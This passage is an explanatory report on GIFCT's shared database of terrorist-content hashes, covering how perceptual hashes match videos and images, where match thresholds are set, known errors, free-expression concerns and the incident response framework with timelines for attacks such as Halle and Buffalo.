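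vPDQ ignores the order of the frames. TMK+PDQF, which Facebook's researchers developed with academics at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, keeps some information about time and compresses a whole video into a hash of fixed size. The program converts the video to 15 frames a second and computes the 256 PDQ numbers for each frame, but it skips the last step and leaves them as numbers instead of turning them into bits. It then makes two kinds of average. The first is a plain average over all the frames, which takes up one kilobyte and describes what the video looks like overall. The second is a set of averages in which the weight of each frame rises and falls in waves over the length of the video. Two videos with the same scenes in a different order have the same plain average but different weighted ones.

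The comparison also has two stages. The program first compares the plain averages by cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures how nearly the two arrows point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher numbers mean closer matches, the reverse of Hamming distance. This first stage takes little computation and rules out most candidates. Pairs that score at least 0.7 go on to a comparison of the weighted averages, where the recommended threshold is again 0.7.

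TMK+PDQF works best on complete videos of the same length. vPDQ can find a clip within a longer recording, but its hashes grow with the length of the video and take more work to search. Neither method is very slow to compute. On a laptop, Dalins and colleagues made a TMK+PDQF hash in about a fortieth of a video's running time, which would be less than half a minute for a recording as long as the Christchurch stream. Each hash took up 258 kilobytes, though, about 8,000 times as much as a PDQ code.

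Perceptual hashes are also harder to search than cryptographic ones. A computer can look up a cryptographic hash almost instantly because any difference rules out a match, but a perceptual hash may match an entry that differs from it in 30 places. Dalins and colleagues cut search times by about a third with a special index. Handling these searches is part of the engineering that a small company takes on when it connects to the pool.

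### Where to set the threshold

A loose threshold produces false matches because real pictures resemble one another. If hashes were random, doubling the PDQ threshold to 60 would still leave a chance of only about 1 in 400 million billion that two of them matched. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* counted about 329,000 distinct images in the shared database. With random hashes, a company could check a billion uploads against all of them at that threshold and expect no false match. No formula predicts how many false matches real pictures will produce, so somebody has to measure it on real images.

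*Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of duplicates in collections of three-dimensional medical images, did this by hand for a different perceptual hash. The team labelled 1,000 pairs below its chosen threshold and 4,000 above it. Of the pairs below it, 99 per cent were true duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the pairs above it. Most of these missed duplicates were close to the threshold, so a looser setting would have caught many of them but also let in more pairs that only looked similar. The team drew its pairs from each image's nearest candidate, so a quarter is not the share of all duplicates that the hash missed.

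When real matches are rare, even a low rate of false matches can make most flags wrong. If a platform received ten million pictures a day, of which 1,000 were copies of known terrorist images, a strict threshold might find 700 of the copies and wrongly flag 100 other pictures, so seven in every eight flags would be right. A looser threshold might find 200 more copies but wrongly flag 20,000 pictures. Fewer than one flag in 20 would then be right, and reviewers would spend nearly all their time on false matches.

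Whether that is worthwhile depends on the platform. Ofcom observed that the appropriate threshold varies with the context, and that platforms can adjust their hash functions to suit. A company can tolerate more false flags if it has hundreds of reviewers rather than three, or if it sends each match to a person instead of blocking it at upload. It may also want a looser setting in the first hours after an attack, when YouTube, for instance, chose to remove too much.

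GIFCT leaves such choices to its members. According to its report, each platform decides how to use the database based on its terms of service, how it operates, and its technical and human resources. A common threshold would have required the founders to agree on how much wrongful removal to tolerate, and they had not even managed to agree on a definition of terrorism. But one member can find an altered copy that another misses using the same hash, so the number of hashes in the pool is a poor measure of how many copies members catch.

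### What accuracy tests have found

Dalins and colleagues tested Facebook's algorithms on 225,887 images and 3,366 videos from ten child abuse investigations, all of which police had already reviewed. They altered each file and checked whether it still matched its original. After a change of format, 99.96 per cent of the images matched at a distance of 30 or less, and nearly 95 per cent kept exactly the same hash. Almost all images reduced to 256 pixels on the longer side still matched, as did most images with added text. Every video matched after a change of format, a reduction in size or stronger compression.

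After one kind of larger visible change, just over half the images fell outside the threshold, and after others the distances approached those between unrelated pictures. The researchers concluded that PDQ is robust when nobody is trying to defeat it, which matches the purpose Facebook's engineers had described.

McKeown and Buchanan reached much the same conclusion with their Flickr photographs. PDQ hashes changed by an average of 2.4 bits after heavy compression, 6 bits after enlargement and 18 bits after reduction to a small thumbnail, all within the threshold. But at least one of the 250,000 photographs ended up 114 bits from its original after compression alone, almost as far as an unrelated picture would be.

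Both studies measured how far copies drift from their originals at a fixed setting. The benchmark that Kazempourradi and colleagues at Original Pictures Technologies published in October 2026 is harder, because it fixes the rate of false matches first and then measures how many copies each method finds. The researchers applied 79 transformations to 2,000 product photographs from online listings and searched for each altered copy in a registry of nearly 100,000 images. They set every method's threshold so that it would wrongly match about one pair in ten million. DINOv2, a general-purpose machine-learning image model, found 65 per cent of the altered copies, and the best specialised copy detector found 75.5 per cent. DINOv2 did best among the methods with permissive licences, which include PDQ, so PDQ must have found a smaller share.

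These results do not show what share of re-uploads GIFCT's members miss. The 79 transformations range from mild to severe and count equally, but most people who re-upload a video may change it very little. Product catalogues also contain many near-identical photographs, which accounted for most of the false matches and lowered the thresholds.

The benchmark allowed one false match in ten million pairs. An upload checked against 329,000 images makes 329,000 pairs, so at that rate about one upload in 30 would match something by mistake. The imaginary platform with ten million pictures a day would have to deal with more than 300,000 false matches a day. A large platform needs a much lower rate, but tightening any one method to reach it means finding fewer copies.

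Machine-learning methods would detect some of those copies, but they need more computing power. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a diagram from Facebook's paper on PDQ that places techniques on a line from exact matching to machine learning, with robustness and the computing power required both increasing along it. Changing methods is also difficult for a shared database. Ofcom pointed out that nobody knows how to convert existing hashes from one function to another, so members would have to compute new ones from the original files, which some members no longer have.

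None of these tests used terrorist videos, but their results agree closely enough to support a general judgement that perceptual hashes reliably catch copies that were only re-saved, resized or compressed, and miss a substantial share of those altered more heavily. Ofcom accepted that image-editing software can change a picture so that current hash functions fail to match it even though a person still recognises it, and it described the search for more resistant functions as unfinished. It also noted that hiding the details of a hash function makes it harder to defeat, while publishing them, as Facebook did, lets outsiders find and correct its mistakes.

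Better hash functions would still not recognise a new video, because they compare how images look, not what they show. Ofcom illustrates this with hamburgers. Two similar photographs of different hamburgers might match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. Similarly, a bystander's recording of an attack would not match the attacker's own footage of the same moment.

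British law may soon hold such tools to formal standards of accuracy. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, can require a service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content. Ofcom's *Draft minimum standards of accuracy* explains that a tool earns accreditation by meeting standards the government approves. The government published those standards on 4 September 2026. Ofcom had advised basing accreditation on audits and had rejected mandatory independent testing, as MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported in May. An audit can establish whether a developer tested its tool properly, but unlike a common benchmark, it need not show which of two tools finds more copies.

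## Choosing what enters the database and correcting mistakes

A match means only that an upload looks like something another company has judged to be terrorist content. If that judgement was wrong, a better hash function will flag more copies of the wrongly listed content. Members therefore need rules about what they may add to the shared database, and a way to find and remove entries that should not be there.

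### From one company's decision to another's

Suppose a moderator at the video site Vimeo finds a clip in which a terrorist group celebrates a bombing. Vimeo removes the clip under its own rules, then checks whether it also fits the taxonomy, GIFCT's written rules on which content members may hash. If it does, Vimeo computes a hash, attaches a label describing the content and adds both to the database. GIFCT (2024) explained in its transparency report for 2023 that a member who adds a hash is asserting that the content fits the taxonomy.

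Some weeks later a user uploads the clip to Pinterest, whose software matches it to Vimeo's entry in the database. Under the process GIFCT sets out, the software then flags the upload for a person to review. If the reviewer confirms the match, Pinterest takes whatever action its own policies call for, which may be none. GIFCT does not remove the clip, because it stores none of the content and does not control what appears on Pinterest.

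Members can still automate removal, as Facebook did when it blocked copies of the Christchurch video at upload. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among people who work on free expression and privacy, warns that such systems often leave little room for human review.

Even where a person does check the content, their decision may depend heavily on the first company's. GIFCT's staff interviewed every member in February 2021 and found that most had small review teams and very few linguists, and many had no terrorism specialist, according to GIFCT (2021), a collection of papers on how to widen the taxonomy. A reviewer who cannot understand the speech in a video will probably trust the company that labelled it. One company's mistake can therefore easily spread to several others, even though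 each decides separately.

Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, and they must follow a code of conduct. At the end of 2025, GIFCT listed 23 services and companies, out of 39 members, that had connected to the database or were connecting. Some of the others have little use for it, such as messaging services with end-to-end encryption, which cannot see their users' pictures to compare them. Governments have no access, and GIFCT reported that none formally requested data from the database in 2023.

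### Why the companies started with a United Nations list

Under the original rule, a member could add an image or video only if it had removed the item from its own service as terrorist content and the item came from an organisation on the UN sanctions list. GIFCT explained that the founders chose this narrow scope to find common ground, because they each defined terrorism differently.

The list let any company defend removing an Islamic State video by citing a UN Security Council decision, and none had to adopt a competitor's policy. A narrow rule also made the hashes more useful, because a member gains nothing from a hash of content its own rules allow. GIFCT gave another reason for caution, that a match could lead a company to a particular user's post and have consequences for that user.

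The rule worked badly when an attacker belonged to no listed group. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, published a 1,518-page manifesto beforehand. The Christchurch attacker cited him as an inspiration. Later in 2019, the man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, cited the Christchurch attacker. As late as July 2021, members could not add any of the three men's manifestos to the database.

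The manifestos' format was a second obstacle, because they usually circulate as PDFs and the database accepted only images and videos. Members could therefore share hashes of the Christchurch video under the exception made in March 2019, but not hashes of the Christchurch attacker's manifesto, which the El Paso attacker said had inspired him.

GIFCT had turned that exception into a standing rule in 2019. When it declared that an attack met the conditions of its crisis procedure, members could hash footage from the attacker or an accomplice, whatever the perpetrators' ideology. The rule did not cover written propaganda, or material from far-right groups that had not just carried out an attack. In July 2021 about 93 per cent of the hashed content still came from organisations on the UN list.

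Many people whom GIFCT's human rights assessors consulted considered the database discriminatory because it concentrated on Islamist material and covered white supremacists much less. GIFCT largely accepted the criticism. In its current description of the database, it refers to an "Islamist extremist-bias" in counter-terrorism as a whole, which it hopes to reduce by widening the taxonomy.

### Lists or behaviour

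In the 2021 interviews, members discussed widening the rules either by adding more official lists or by describing types of content and accepting anything that fitted the description.

Adding more lists of terrorist groups would have been easier to explain, since anyone can look up which groups are on them. But members worried that Western governments' lists reflected Western concerns, and that other governments would press companies to use lists that named journalists, activists or opposition parties as terrorists. Lists also work poorly when membership is unclear, because a moderator can rarely prove that an account's owner belongs to a group unless the account displays the group's name or symbols.

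Descriptions of behaviour can cover a new group or a lone attacker before a government acts. But ordinary people do many of the same things. Members noted that instructions for making explosives also appear in forums about hunting, military training and fireworks. Advice on injuring someone is common in discussions of self-defence. A rule against such instructions could therefore cover a lot of material unrelated to terrorism.

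GIFCT also commissioned papers from outside experts. Drawing on them, the academics Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole argued for a taxonomy that applied everywhere, favoured no ideology, and considered the content itself as well as the people who produced it. GIFCT moved in that direction, but slowly. It said that it lacked the staff to maintain a worldwide list of extremist groups, and in July 2021 it announced three limited additions:

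- manifestos by terrorist or violent extremist attackers
- publications that carry a terrorist group's branding, such as magazines
- web addresses that Tech Against Terrorism had flagged to companies through its own reporting system

Each addition has fairly clear limits. A group's logo on the cover of a magazine shows who produced it, and a manifesto qualifies because its author carried out an attack. The web addresses brought in a wider set of groups, because Tech Against Terrorism's system included far-right organisations designated by the Five Eyes countries.

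The rules now depend less on any one list, but who made an item still matters. GIFCT said that it keeps no list of its own and takes the UN's approach into account when it decides whether a producer is a terrorist or violent extremist entity. Members then label the hash by behaviour. A video of someone praising a bombing does not qualify merely because the praise is repellent. "Violent extremist entity" has no agreed definition either, and members' disagreements about whether an item belongs in the database are most often about its producer.

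### What the database contains

GIFCT (2025), the annual report for 2024, and the reports for the years on either side of it give comparable totals.

| At the end of | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.3 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 390,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| Images | 290,000 | 330,000 | 329,000 |
| Videos | 96,000 | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Texts | 200 | 200 | 200 |
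| Hashes with a behaviour label | 85% | 91% | 92% |
| Hashes with an incident label | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| Hashes with feedback | 2% | 2% | 2% |

These figures are approximate and do not always agree with what GIFCT wrote about them. In its report for 2024, GIFCT put the year's increase in distinct items at 38,000, but the total in the previous report implies an increase of 18,000.

The database has about six hashes for every distinct item, probably in part because members use several hash functions, so one picture can have both a PDQ hash and one from Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Altered copies of the same picture add more. In 2025 the number of hashes rose by about 123,500 while the number of distinct items stayed the same, which suggests that members mostly added new versions of familiar material or that new items replaced ones they had removed. The number of hashes is therefore a poor guide to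 how much terrorist content the companies have identified.

Two hundred texts is surprisingly few, given that manifestos and branded magazines were two of the three additions made in 2021. Texts make up about one in 2,000 distinct items, and their number did not visibly change in two years. There are far fewer manifestos than propaganda pictures, so a small number may be enough to cover the most important ones, but the database still consists almost entirely of images and videos.

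At the end of 2025, 75.62 per cent of behaviour labels were for glorification of terrorist acts. The rest were for graphic violence (16.02 per cent), recruitment and instruction (6.29 per cent), and imminent, credible threats (2.07 per cent). Since 92 per cent of hashes had a behaviour label, about 70 per cent of all hashes in the database were labelled as glorification.

In 2021 GIFCT defined glorification as content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact." This label depends on interpretation more than any other. A threat to bomb a named building is fairly easy to recognise, but a reviewer has to understand tone, language and politics to distinguish praise for an attack from a news report about people praising it. *Tech Against Terrorism's Understanding hash list sizes* notes more generally that context often determines whether terrorist material breaks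 a platform's rules. A hash carries none of that context, so it will match the same picture in a recruitment post and in a professor's lecture slides.

It is harder to tell whether the database still concentrates on Islamist groups. Members can add an optional ideology label to each hash, with choices including white supremacy, Islamist extremism and Hindutva, a form of Hindu nationalism. Only 7 per cent of hashes had a label at the end of 2023, up from less than 1 per cent a year earlier. The rest could not be sorted by ideology, so the published figures did not show how far the changes since 2021 had corrected the imbalance.

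Incident labels are more informative. At the end of 2025, about 303,000 hashes had one, including 90,772 for Christchurch. That was nearly 4 per cent of the entire database, more than six years after the attack. A killing in Udaipur, India, in June 2022 had more, at 119,764. Christchurch, Udaipur and the attacks in Buffalo, New York, and Halle, Germany, together accounted for 95 per cent of the hashes with incident labels. A livestreamed shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, had only three.

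The differences reflect how many versions of each video members found and chose to hash, not how many people saw it. One company that hashes every copy it finds can make an incident look much larger. The differences do show how long a video keeps returning. Members shared about 800 versions of the Christchurch footage within days, and they were still finding and hashing new copies of material from several attacks long after the emergencies ended.

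### The Rick Astley video and other known errors

In 2022 two hashes in the database matched a music video by the pop singer Rick Astley. An error like this can happen either because a company hashed the wrong file or because it correctly hashed a terrorist video that shares some frames with an innocent one. In the first case the company should delete the hash, but in the second it might want to keep the hash and require a closer match.

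The database of more than two million hashes may have contained more mistakes than the two that were found. Those two were unusually easy to notice, because almost any reviewer would recognise a famous pop video as harmless. A wrongly labelled Arabic news broadcast could stay in the database much longer, especially if the reviewers who saw the matches did not speak Arabic.

Members audited their hashes, and the total fell from about 2.3 million to about 2.1 million. Some of that drop may not reflect errors, because companies also delete hashes when they no longer hold the original content or when terrorist groups have changed how they use it. GIFCT (2022), the transparency report for that year, also presented the results of the organisation's first sampling of hashes to check their quality. Random sampling is the best way to estimate how many errors remain, because it includes hashes that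 nobody has complained about.

A second clean-up seems to have followed in 2024. The total fell slightly, which GIFCT attributed to members reviewing their entries and removing those they no longer needed. The changes were probably larger than the fall in the total, because the number of hashes with an incident label dropped by roughly 110,000, from 18 to 13 per cent of all hashes. Most of that drop came from hashes labelled for the Udaipur attack. The number of distinct videos fell by about 18,000. Members evidently revised a large part of what they had shared about Udaipur, though some of those hashes may have stayed in the database without their label.

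These audits are limited because GIFCT holds no copies of the content, so it cannot check a hash against the original file. The company that added the hash can do so only while it still has the file, and privacy laws require companies to delete removed content after a certain period. Some companies then delete the hash as well. If a company keeps the hash, it continues to match uploads after the best evidence of whether it was correct is gone. A reviewer can still judge a matching upload, but only when one appears.

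Plaintiffs in lawsuits in 2022 alleged that a company had deliberately used the database against competitors of OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult content. They claimed the company had gotten performers' material marked as terrorist so that social media platforms would suppress it. The accused companies denied this, and the allegation is unproven.

The database's design makes the claim possible but hard to believe in full. One member can add a hash without another's approval, so an employee with access could in principle enter a false one. But a hash identifies a particular picture or video, not a person, so a false entry could affect copies of an old photograph but would not match a performer's new ones or mark the whole account. Any reviewer at another company who looked at the match would also see at once that it was not terrorist propaganda, so the scheme would work best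 on platforms that acted on matches automatically.

Outsiders cannot check for such entries, because only members can search the database. Whoever runs it is best placed to investigate. Meta, itself a member, ran it until 2022, when GIFCT took over management and oversight. Accusations against a member therefore no longer have to go to a competitor or to the accused company itself for investigation.

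### Few second opinions

Members can record whether they agree with a hash's label and whether they think the item belongs in the database, and every participating member can see the response. The company that added the hash may then reconsider and remove it, but disagreement alone does not delete it.

GIFCT reported that, by the end of 2023, at least one company besides the contributor had given an opinion on about 45,000 hashes. Members disputed the label for 5 per cent of these hashes, or about 2,250. They disputed whether the item met the taxonomy's criteria for less than 0.01 per cent, or fewer than five.

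Those numbers cover only about 2 per cent of the database. If one hash in every 100 were wrong and members had chosen which hashes to check at random, they would have come across about 450 wrong ones. Fewer than five disputes would then be strong evidence that errors were much rarer. But the choice is not random, because members see a hash when something on their service matches it, and they may be more likely to respond to familiar propaganda that they can assess quickly. The low rate of disputes is therefore weak evidence about the other 98 per cent, most of which only the contributor has assessed.

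Companies also have little reason to give feedback. If Pinterest decides that Vimeo's hash is wrong, it can ignore the match and move on. Recording the disagreement takes extra time and mostly benefits other platforms and their users, whereas adding a hash saves the contributor work later.

### Free expression and lost evidence

The main objection to the database is that a private pool can spread censorship as efficiently as protection. The Global Network Initiative raised several versions of this concern. Definitions of terrorism differ between countries, so companies may gradually apply a system built for extreme cases to less serious ones. Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages are more likely than others to lose posts or accounts by mistake. Small platforms have fewer people to catch such errors. Governments are also showing more interest in shared databases and may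 try to influence what goes into them.

Evidence can also be lost even when everyone applies the rules correctly. Suppose an armed group films its fighters killing prisoners and publishes the video as propaganda, and a member company hashes it. The video may also reveal the killers' faces, the place and the commander who gave the order. If a witness later uploads a copy to preserve it, a platform may block the upload before any investigator sees it.

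GIFCT's graphic violence label shows how much the two kinds of material overlap. Its 2021 definition covered the murder, execution, rape and torture of defenceless people, and gave the exploitation of prisoners as an example. Many of these acts are war crimes when committed in an armed conflict. At the end of 2025 the label applied to roughly 350,000 hashes. Nobody knows how many of the underlying items would help a prosecutor, and copies of some may survive elsewhere. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy matches, but it can't be used to recover a lost video.

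The Global Network Initiative's summary gives no case in which a GIFCT hash led to the loss of evidence, and we cannot tell from the mechanism alone how often that happens. Platforms were already removing such videos under their own rules before they pooled hashes. Pooling adds to the risk because it can lead many services to remove copies at once, including smaller sites where a deleted video might otherwise have survived.

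GIFCT replies that it limits the database to severe content on which members broadly agree, shares no user data and leaves every removal decision to the platform. Platforms do make these decisions themselves, so GIFCT cannot order content removed. But this is a less convincing answer to the problem of platforms repeating one another's mistakes, because companies join the pool so that one member's judgement can help the others act faster.

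GIFCT has acknowledged the problem with evidence more directly. Its human rights assessors recommended that it bring governments, companies and civil society together to promote legal exceptions for content with value as evidence. Such an exception could let a company remove a video from public view but keep a copy for investigators beyond the normal deletion date. In its 2022 report, GIFCT described the discussions as ongoing. It cannot create an exception alone because legislators would have to act.

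One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought abandoning shared hashes was probably riskier than using them, particularly for children and potential victims of violence. That is a reasonable argument for having a database, but it does not settle how many checks the database should have. A company could keep blocking copies of a massacre video while preserving the original, telling users why it had removed their posts and letting them challenge the decision.

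### The 2024 review and the figures nobody publishes

GIFCT asked for outside help with these problems in 2024. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, led a working group of member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. *GIFCT's Year Four Working Groups* describes the group's task as reviewing the rules for inclusion, looking for gaps and suggesting how to expand the rules. START's researchers then wrote a review of the database, how members used it and how well the taxonomy worked.

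The review recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and in February 2025 GIFCT promised to carry out recommendations over the following months (GIFCT, 2025). GIFCT also learned from the working group that members faced barriers to giving feedback and using other functions. It drew on the group's findings when it built Compass, an online portal where members can find GIFCT's tools and guidance.

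By the end of 2025, the share of hashes with feedback was still about 2 per cent. A portal may take more than a few months to change how moderators work, and the share could have risen slightly without changing the rounded figure. But this is the most relevant measure that GIFCT publishes, and the rounded figure had not changed in two years. GIFCT plans to form a new group of members in 2026 to consider further changes, including ways to analyse audio and share web addresses. Those additions could help catch material that picture hashes miss, but would also give members more entries to check.

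Correcting mistakes also depends on users appealing when their posts are removed. A company must have an appeals process to join GIFCT, so a Pinterest user could challenge the removal of a video. If Pinterest restored the video, the hash Vimeo added would stay in the database and could match the same video on other platforms. The correction would reach those platforms only if Pinterest reported its disagreement and Vimeo agreed to remove the hash. The user might never learn that the shared database was involved.

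Members do not publish how many items they remove because of a match, how many of those removals users appeal or how many appeals succeed. GIFCT requires members to publish regular transparency reports with their total number of removals, but that total can combine removals prompted by user reports, a company's own detection tools and matches with a competitor's hash. The human rights assessors recommended that GIFCT work with outside groups to develop measures of how members use the database. In 2022 GIFCT postponed the recommendation so that its board and advisers could consider it the following year.

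## Responding while an attack is spreading online

Members add the vast majority of hashes on ordinary days, according to GIFCT's *How We Implement Our Mission and Our Incident Response Framework* (2023). When an attacker films a killing, they have much less time because copies can spread within minutes. The database has no matching hashes, and a moderator who finds a copy may not know whether it is genuine or which other services have it. GIFCT's Incident Response Framework sets rules for when members start pooling hashes and information about a particular attack, and which outsiders GIFCT notifies.

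### From the first alert to the debrief

The response begins before anyone knows whether a video exists, when a member company or GIFCT's own staff notice reports of an attack and pass them on so that moderators elsewhere can start looking for one. GIFCT reported that it and its members alerted one another to 113 incidents of offline violence in 2025, but it activated the framework only 14 times.

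Staff then have to find out whether the attacker or an accomplice produced any footage, and whether it is online. Eyewitnesses may mention a camera hours before anyone finds a recording. Convincing fakes could make this harder and lead members to hash something the attacker never made. When GIFCT reviewed the framework with outside experts in 2024, one widespread concern was that people would circulate AI-generated content around attacks.

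If the footage exists, the decision passes to the Operating Board, the company representatives who govern GIFCT, with the executive director taking part as needed. In *Content Incident Protocol*, a guide to the version in force until 2025, GIFCT stressed that no single person or company could activate the protocol. A joint decision prevents one company from declaring an emergency for its own reasons, but it requires several people to be reachable at short notice. GIFCT has activated the protocol on a Saturday afternoon and, for an attack in Levittown, Pennsylvania, at 12:41 a.m.

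GIFCT then alerts every member and opens the database to hashes of the attacker's footage, under a label reserved for that attack. Each company still decides what to do with a match, and the label lets it treat these hashes differently from the rest. For example, a company might block every match with the new label for a day while sending all other matches to a reviewer.

GIFCT also informs its Independent Advisory Committee and the government of the country where the attack took place. Informing the government is not always simple. After a killing and hostage-taking by attackers affiliated with Islamic State in Volgograd in August 2024, GIFCT (2024) asked the United Nations to relay the alert to Russia.

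Most activations last about a day. GIFCT decides when to end one by considering how long ago the violence stopped and whether members still see people trying to upload new versions. Members can keep adding hashes afterwards, and GIFCT can reopen the case. *CIP Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Eskişehir, Türkiye* (2024), GIFCT's notice about a livestreamed stabbing, kept that option open in case members reported a substantial rise in copies. The last step is a debrief, where members, governments and civil society groups review what happened and discuss what to change.

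### Why most attacks do not qualify

From 2019 to 2025 the most serious kind of activation was the Content Incident Protocol. GIFCT required four things before it could begin:

- a terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event in the real world
- live or recorded video from the perpetrator or an accomplice
- murder or attempted murder in that video
- copies on members' platforms, or so many elsewhere that their arrival there seemed inevitable

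The rule about who made the video excludes a bystander's phone recording, even if it shows the same killing. A bystander may be warning people or preserving evidence, whereas an attacker who streams a murder is using the platform as part of the attack. In its 2023 explanation, GIFCT described the framework as a response to deliberate misuse of technology, "not intended to address every instance of violence." It linked the framework's careful design to freedom of expression and access to information.

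The rules for activating the protocol excluded even a killing that French officials declared an act of terrorism. In October 2020, an attacker killed a schoolteacher in the street in Conflans-Sainte-Honorine, near Paris, and an image of the victim appeared on several platforms. GIFCT did not activate the protocol because the attacker had not streamed the killing and the image was not spreading fast, according to its *Statement on October 16 Paris Attack* (2020). The companies still exchanged hashes of the image, but without the protocol's formal alerts.

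A lower threshold for activating the framework would make the alerts easier to ignore. If GIFCT had activated it for all 113 incidents in 2025, members would have received an emergency alert about every three days, mostly about attacks with little or no content for them to find.

### Halle, the first formal use

Accounts differ on where the protocol came from. GIFCT (2020) dated its creation to April 2019, the month after the Christchurch attack and before the Christchurch Call existed. GIFCT (2022), a working-group paper led by New Zealand's government, describes it as growing out of the Call's own crisis plan in the second half of 2019. Both may be partly right if the companies drafted the protocol in April and reworked it once governments were involved. Either way, the protocol formalized what the companies had improvised in March. GIFCT now lists its response to Christchurch as a "prototype"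 activation.

In September 2019, company staff, European police and government officials tested the protocol at Europol's headquarters in The Hague by talking through a six-part scenario. The first real case came on 9 October, when a gunman killed two people in the German city of Halle after trying to attack a synagogue, and streamed the violence on Twitch.

The founding companies were in contact by about 5 a.m. Pacific time (2 p.m. in Halle), according to the timeline GIFCT (2019) published the following week. Witnesses had reported that the attacker wore a camera, so the companies knew a video might exist. They did not confirm that one did until about 9.15, when GIFCT learned that copies were circulating on services outside its membership. Twitch had already removed the recording. The board activated the Content Incident Protocol at 10.09, and GIFCT ended the activation at 8.17 the next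 morning, 22 hours later.

More than five hours passed between the companies' first contact and the activation. The board took at most 54 minutes of that to decide, and the search for the video took most of the rest. GIFCT nevertheless promised to streamline its decision-making and to communicate more with outsiders.

After the Halle attack, members hashed 36 distinct videos, compared with more than 800 after Christchurch, and GIFCT called the Halle footage "significantly less impactful online." Tech Against Terrorism (2019) reported its director's view that the protocol had minimised re-uploads. The comparison with Christchurch is weak evidence for that, because the Halle video had a smaller audience to begin with. Twitch said about five people watched it live and just over 2,000 saw the recording (Fortune, 2019), while the original Christchurch video on Facebook had about 4,000 views.

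The companies had better evidence, but according to The Guardian's *Germany shooting* (2019), they declined to disclose how many people saw the Halle footage on their services or how many copies their systems caught. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, urged them to publish the data so that outsiders could judge whether the protocol worked.

GIFCT activated the protocol again in May 2020, after a gunman streamed an attack in Glendale, Arizona. *Update on Glendale, AZ Shooting* (GIFCT, 2020) lists nearly the same steps as those taken after the Halle attack. In 2021 GIFCT added two lower levels of response. A Content Incident covered photographs, audio or text from an attacker, and would have been a better fit for a case like the one near Paris. An Incident, the lowest level, covered attacks that drew international attention or seemed to have a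 large online element, even if nobody knew what the attacker had produced. Members could share hashes of an attacker's material at the upper two levels but not at the lowest.

### Buffalo by the clock

On Saturday 14 May 2022, a gunman attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the shooting on Twitch. The times below are Eastern. The time the shooting started is from ADL, and the rest are from the notice that GIFCT (2022) issued and then updated.

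| Time | Event | After the shooting began |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 2.30 p.m. | Shooting begins | – |
| 4.52 p.m. | GIFCT activates the protocol | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| 6.04 p.m. | GIFCT announces this publicly | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Sunday, 6.31 p.m. | GIFCT ends the activation | 28 hours 1 minute |

Twitch cut the Buffalo attack stream within two minutes of the first violence, according to computer scientist Hany Farid, quoted in the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*. That was much faster than Facebook's response to Christchurch, but someone had already saved a copy. For more than two hours after the stream ended, companies that found the video could block it on their own services but could not yet share its hash with rivals through GIFCT's crisis label.

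During those 142 minutes, the companies were already exchanging information about the shooting, and each could delete what it found. GIFCT's account omits the time when staff confirmed the video, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time went to finding the footage and how much to getting the board's approval. The people involved had practiced the same protocol in a GIFCT exercise four days earlier.

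Over the 25 hours and 39 minutes of the activation, members added about 870 distinct items, including about 740 images and 130 videos. GIFCT's *Debrief on Buffalo, New York CIP Activation* (2022) defines an item as a cluster of hashes of content that looks the same or nearly the same to a person, so the total measures how many versions members added, not how many people saw them.

The debrief also found that members could hash images of the attacker's manifesto but not the PDF itself. They also could not hash links to copies of the video on other sites, such as file hosts, so the pool had no hashes to catch those links when people posted them on a member's platform. GIFCT had announced ten months earlier that it would add both capabilities, but had not finished building them.

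### Three types in place of three levels

By 2025, the old levels suited fewer of the attacks GIFCT handled. An attacker might leave years of posts across several services and film nothing, or a confused event might go on for days. Under the old rules, both would have been Incidents, the lowest level, which gave moderators little idea of what to look for. GIFCT (2025) announced a revised framework on 24 September, after an independent review and consultations with members and outsiders.

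GIFCT's Incident Response Framework has three types of activation. A Perpetrator Content Incident is for material the attacker made in connection with the attack, and it allows hashes of that material into the database. A Digital Footprint Incident is for an attacker who had a significant online presence but produced no media during the attack. Members share information about the attacker's accounts and methods to help each company check its own service. An Incident Advisory is for events that are too unclear or too drawn out for the other two types, and GIFCT can change it to another type as facts emerge.

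GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes the types as "non-hierarchical", so an advisory can concern a deadlier attack than a Perpetrator Content Incident does. GIFCT used two of the new types for attacks on 10 September 2025, with an advisory for Orem, Utah, and a Digital Footprint Incident for Evergreen, Colorado.

The public definition of a Perpetrator Content Incident is also looser than the old four conditions. It covers content from the perpetrator that relates directly to a terrorist or violent extremist event, with no mention of murder or members' platforms. A video in which an attacker explains his plans could now qualify under the published wording, though GIFCT may apply stricter tests in private.

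### Kuching and three other cases from 2026

GIFCT activated a Perpetrator Content Incident at 8.46 a.m. Eastern time on 21 October 2026 in response to an attack in Kuching, Malaysia. It announced the activation publicly 29 minutes later and ended it at 3.54 p.m. the next day. Members added about 826 distinct items during those 31 hours, according to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Kuching* (2026).

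That is close to the total for Buffalo, but not every attack of this kind produces 800 or 900 versions, as three notices with the same title show. GIFCT issued them in the five weeks before Kuching, for Banga in the Philippines, Rome, and Umhlali in South Africa.

| Attack | Activation to public notice | Activation to close | Distinct items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 25 hours 39 minutes | 870 |
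| Banga, September 2026 | 30 minutes | 71 hours 32 minutes | 3 |
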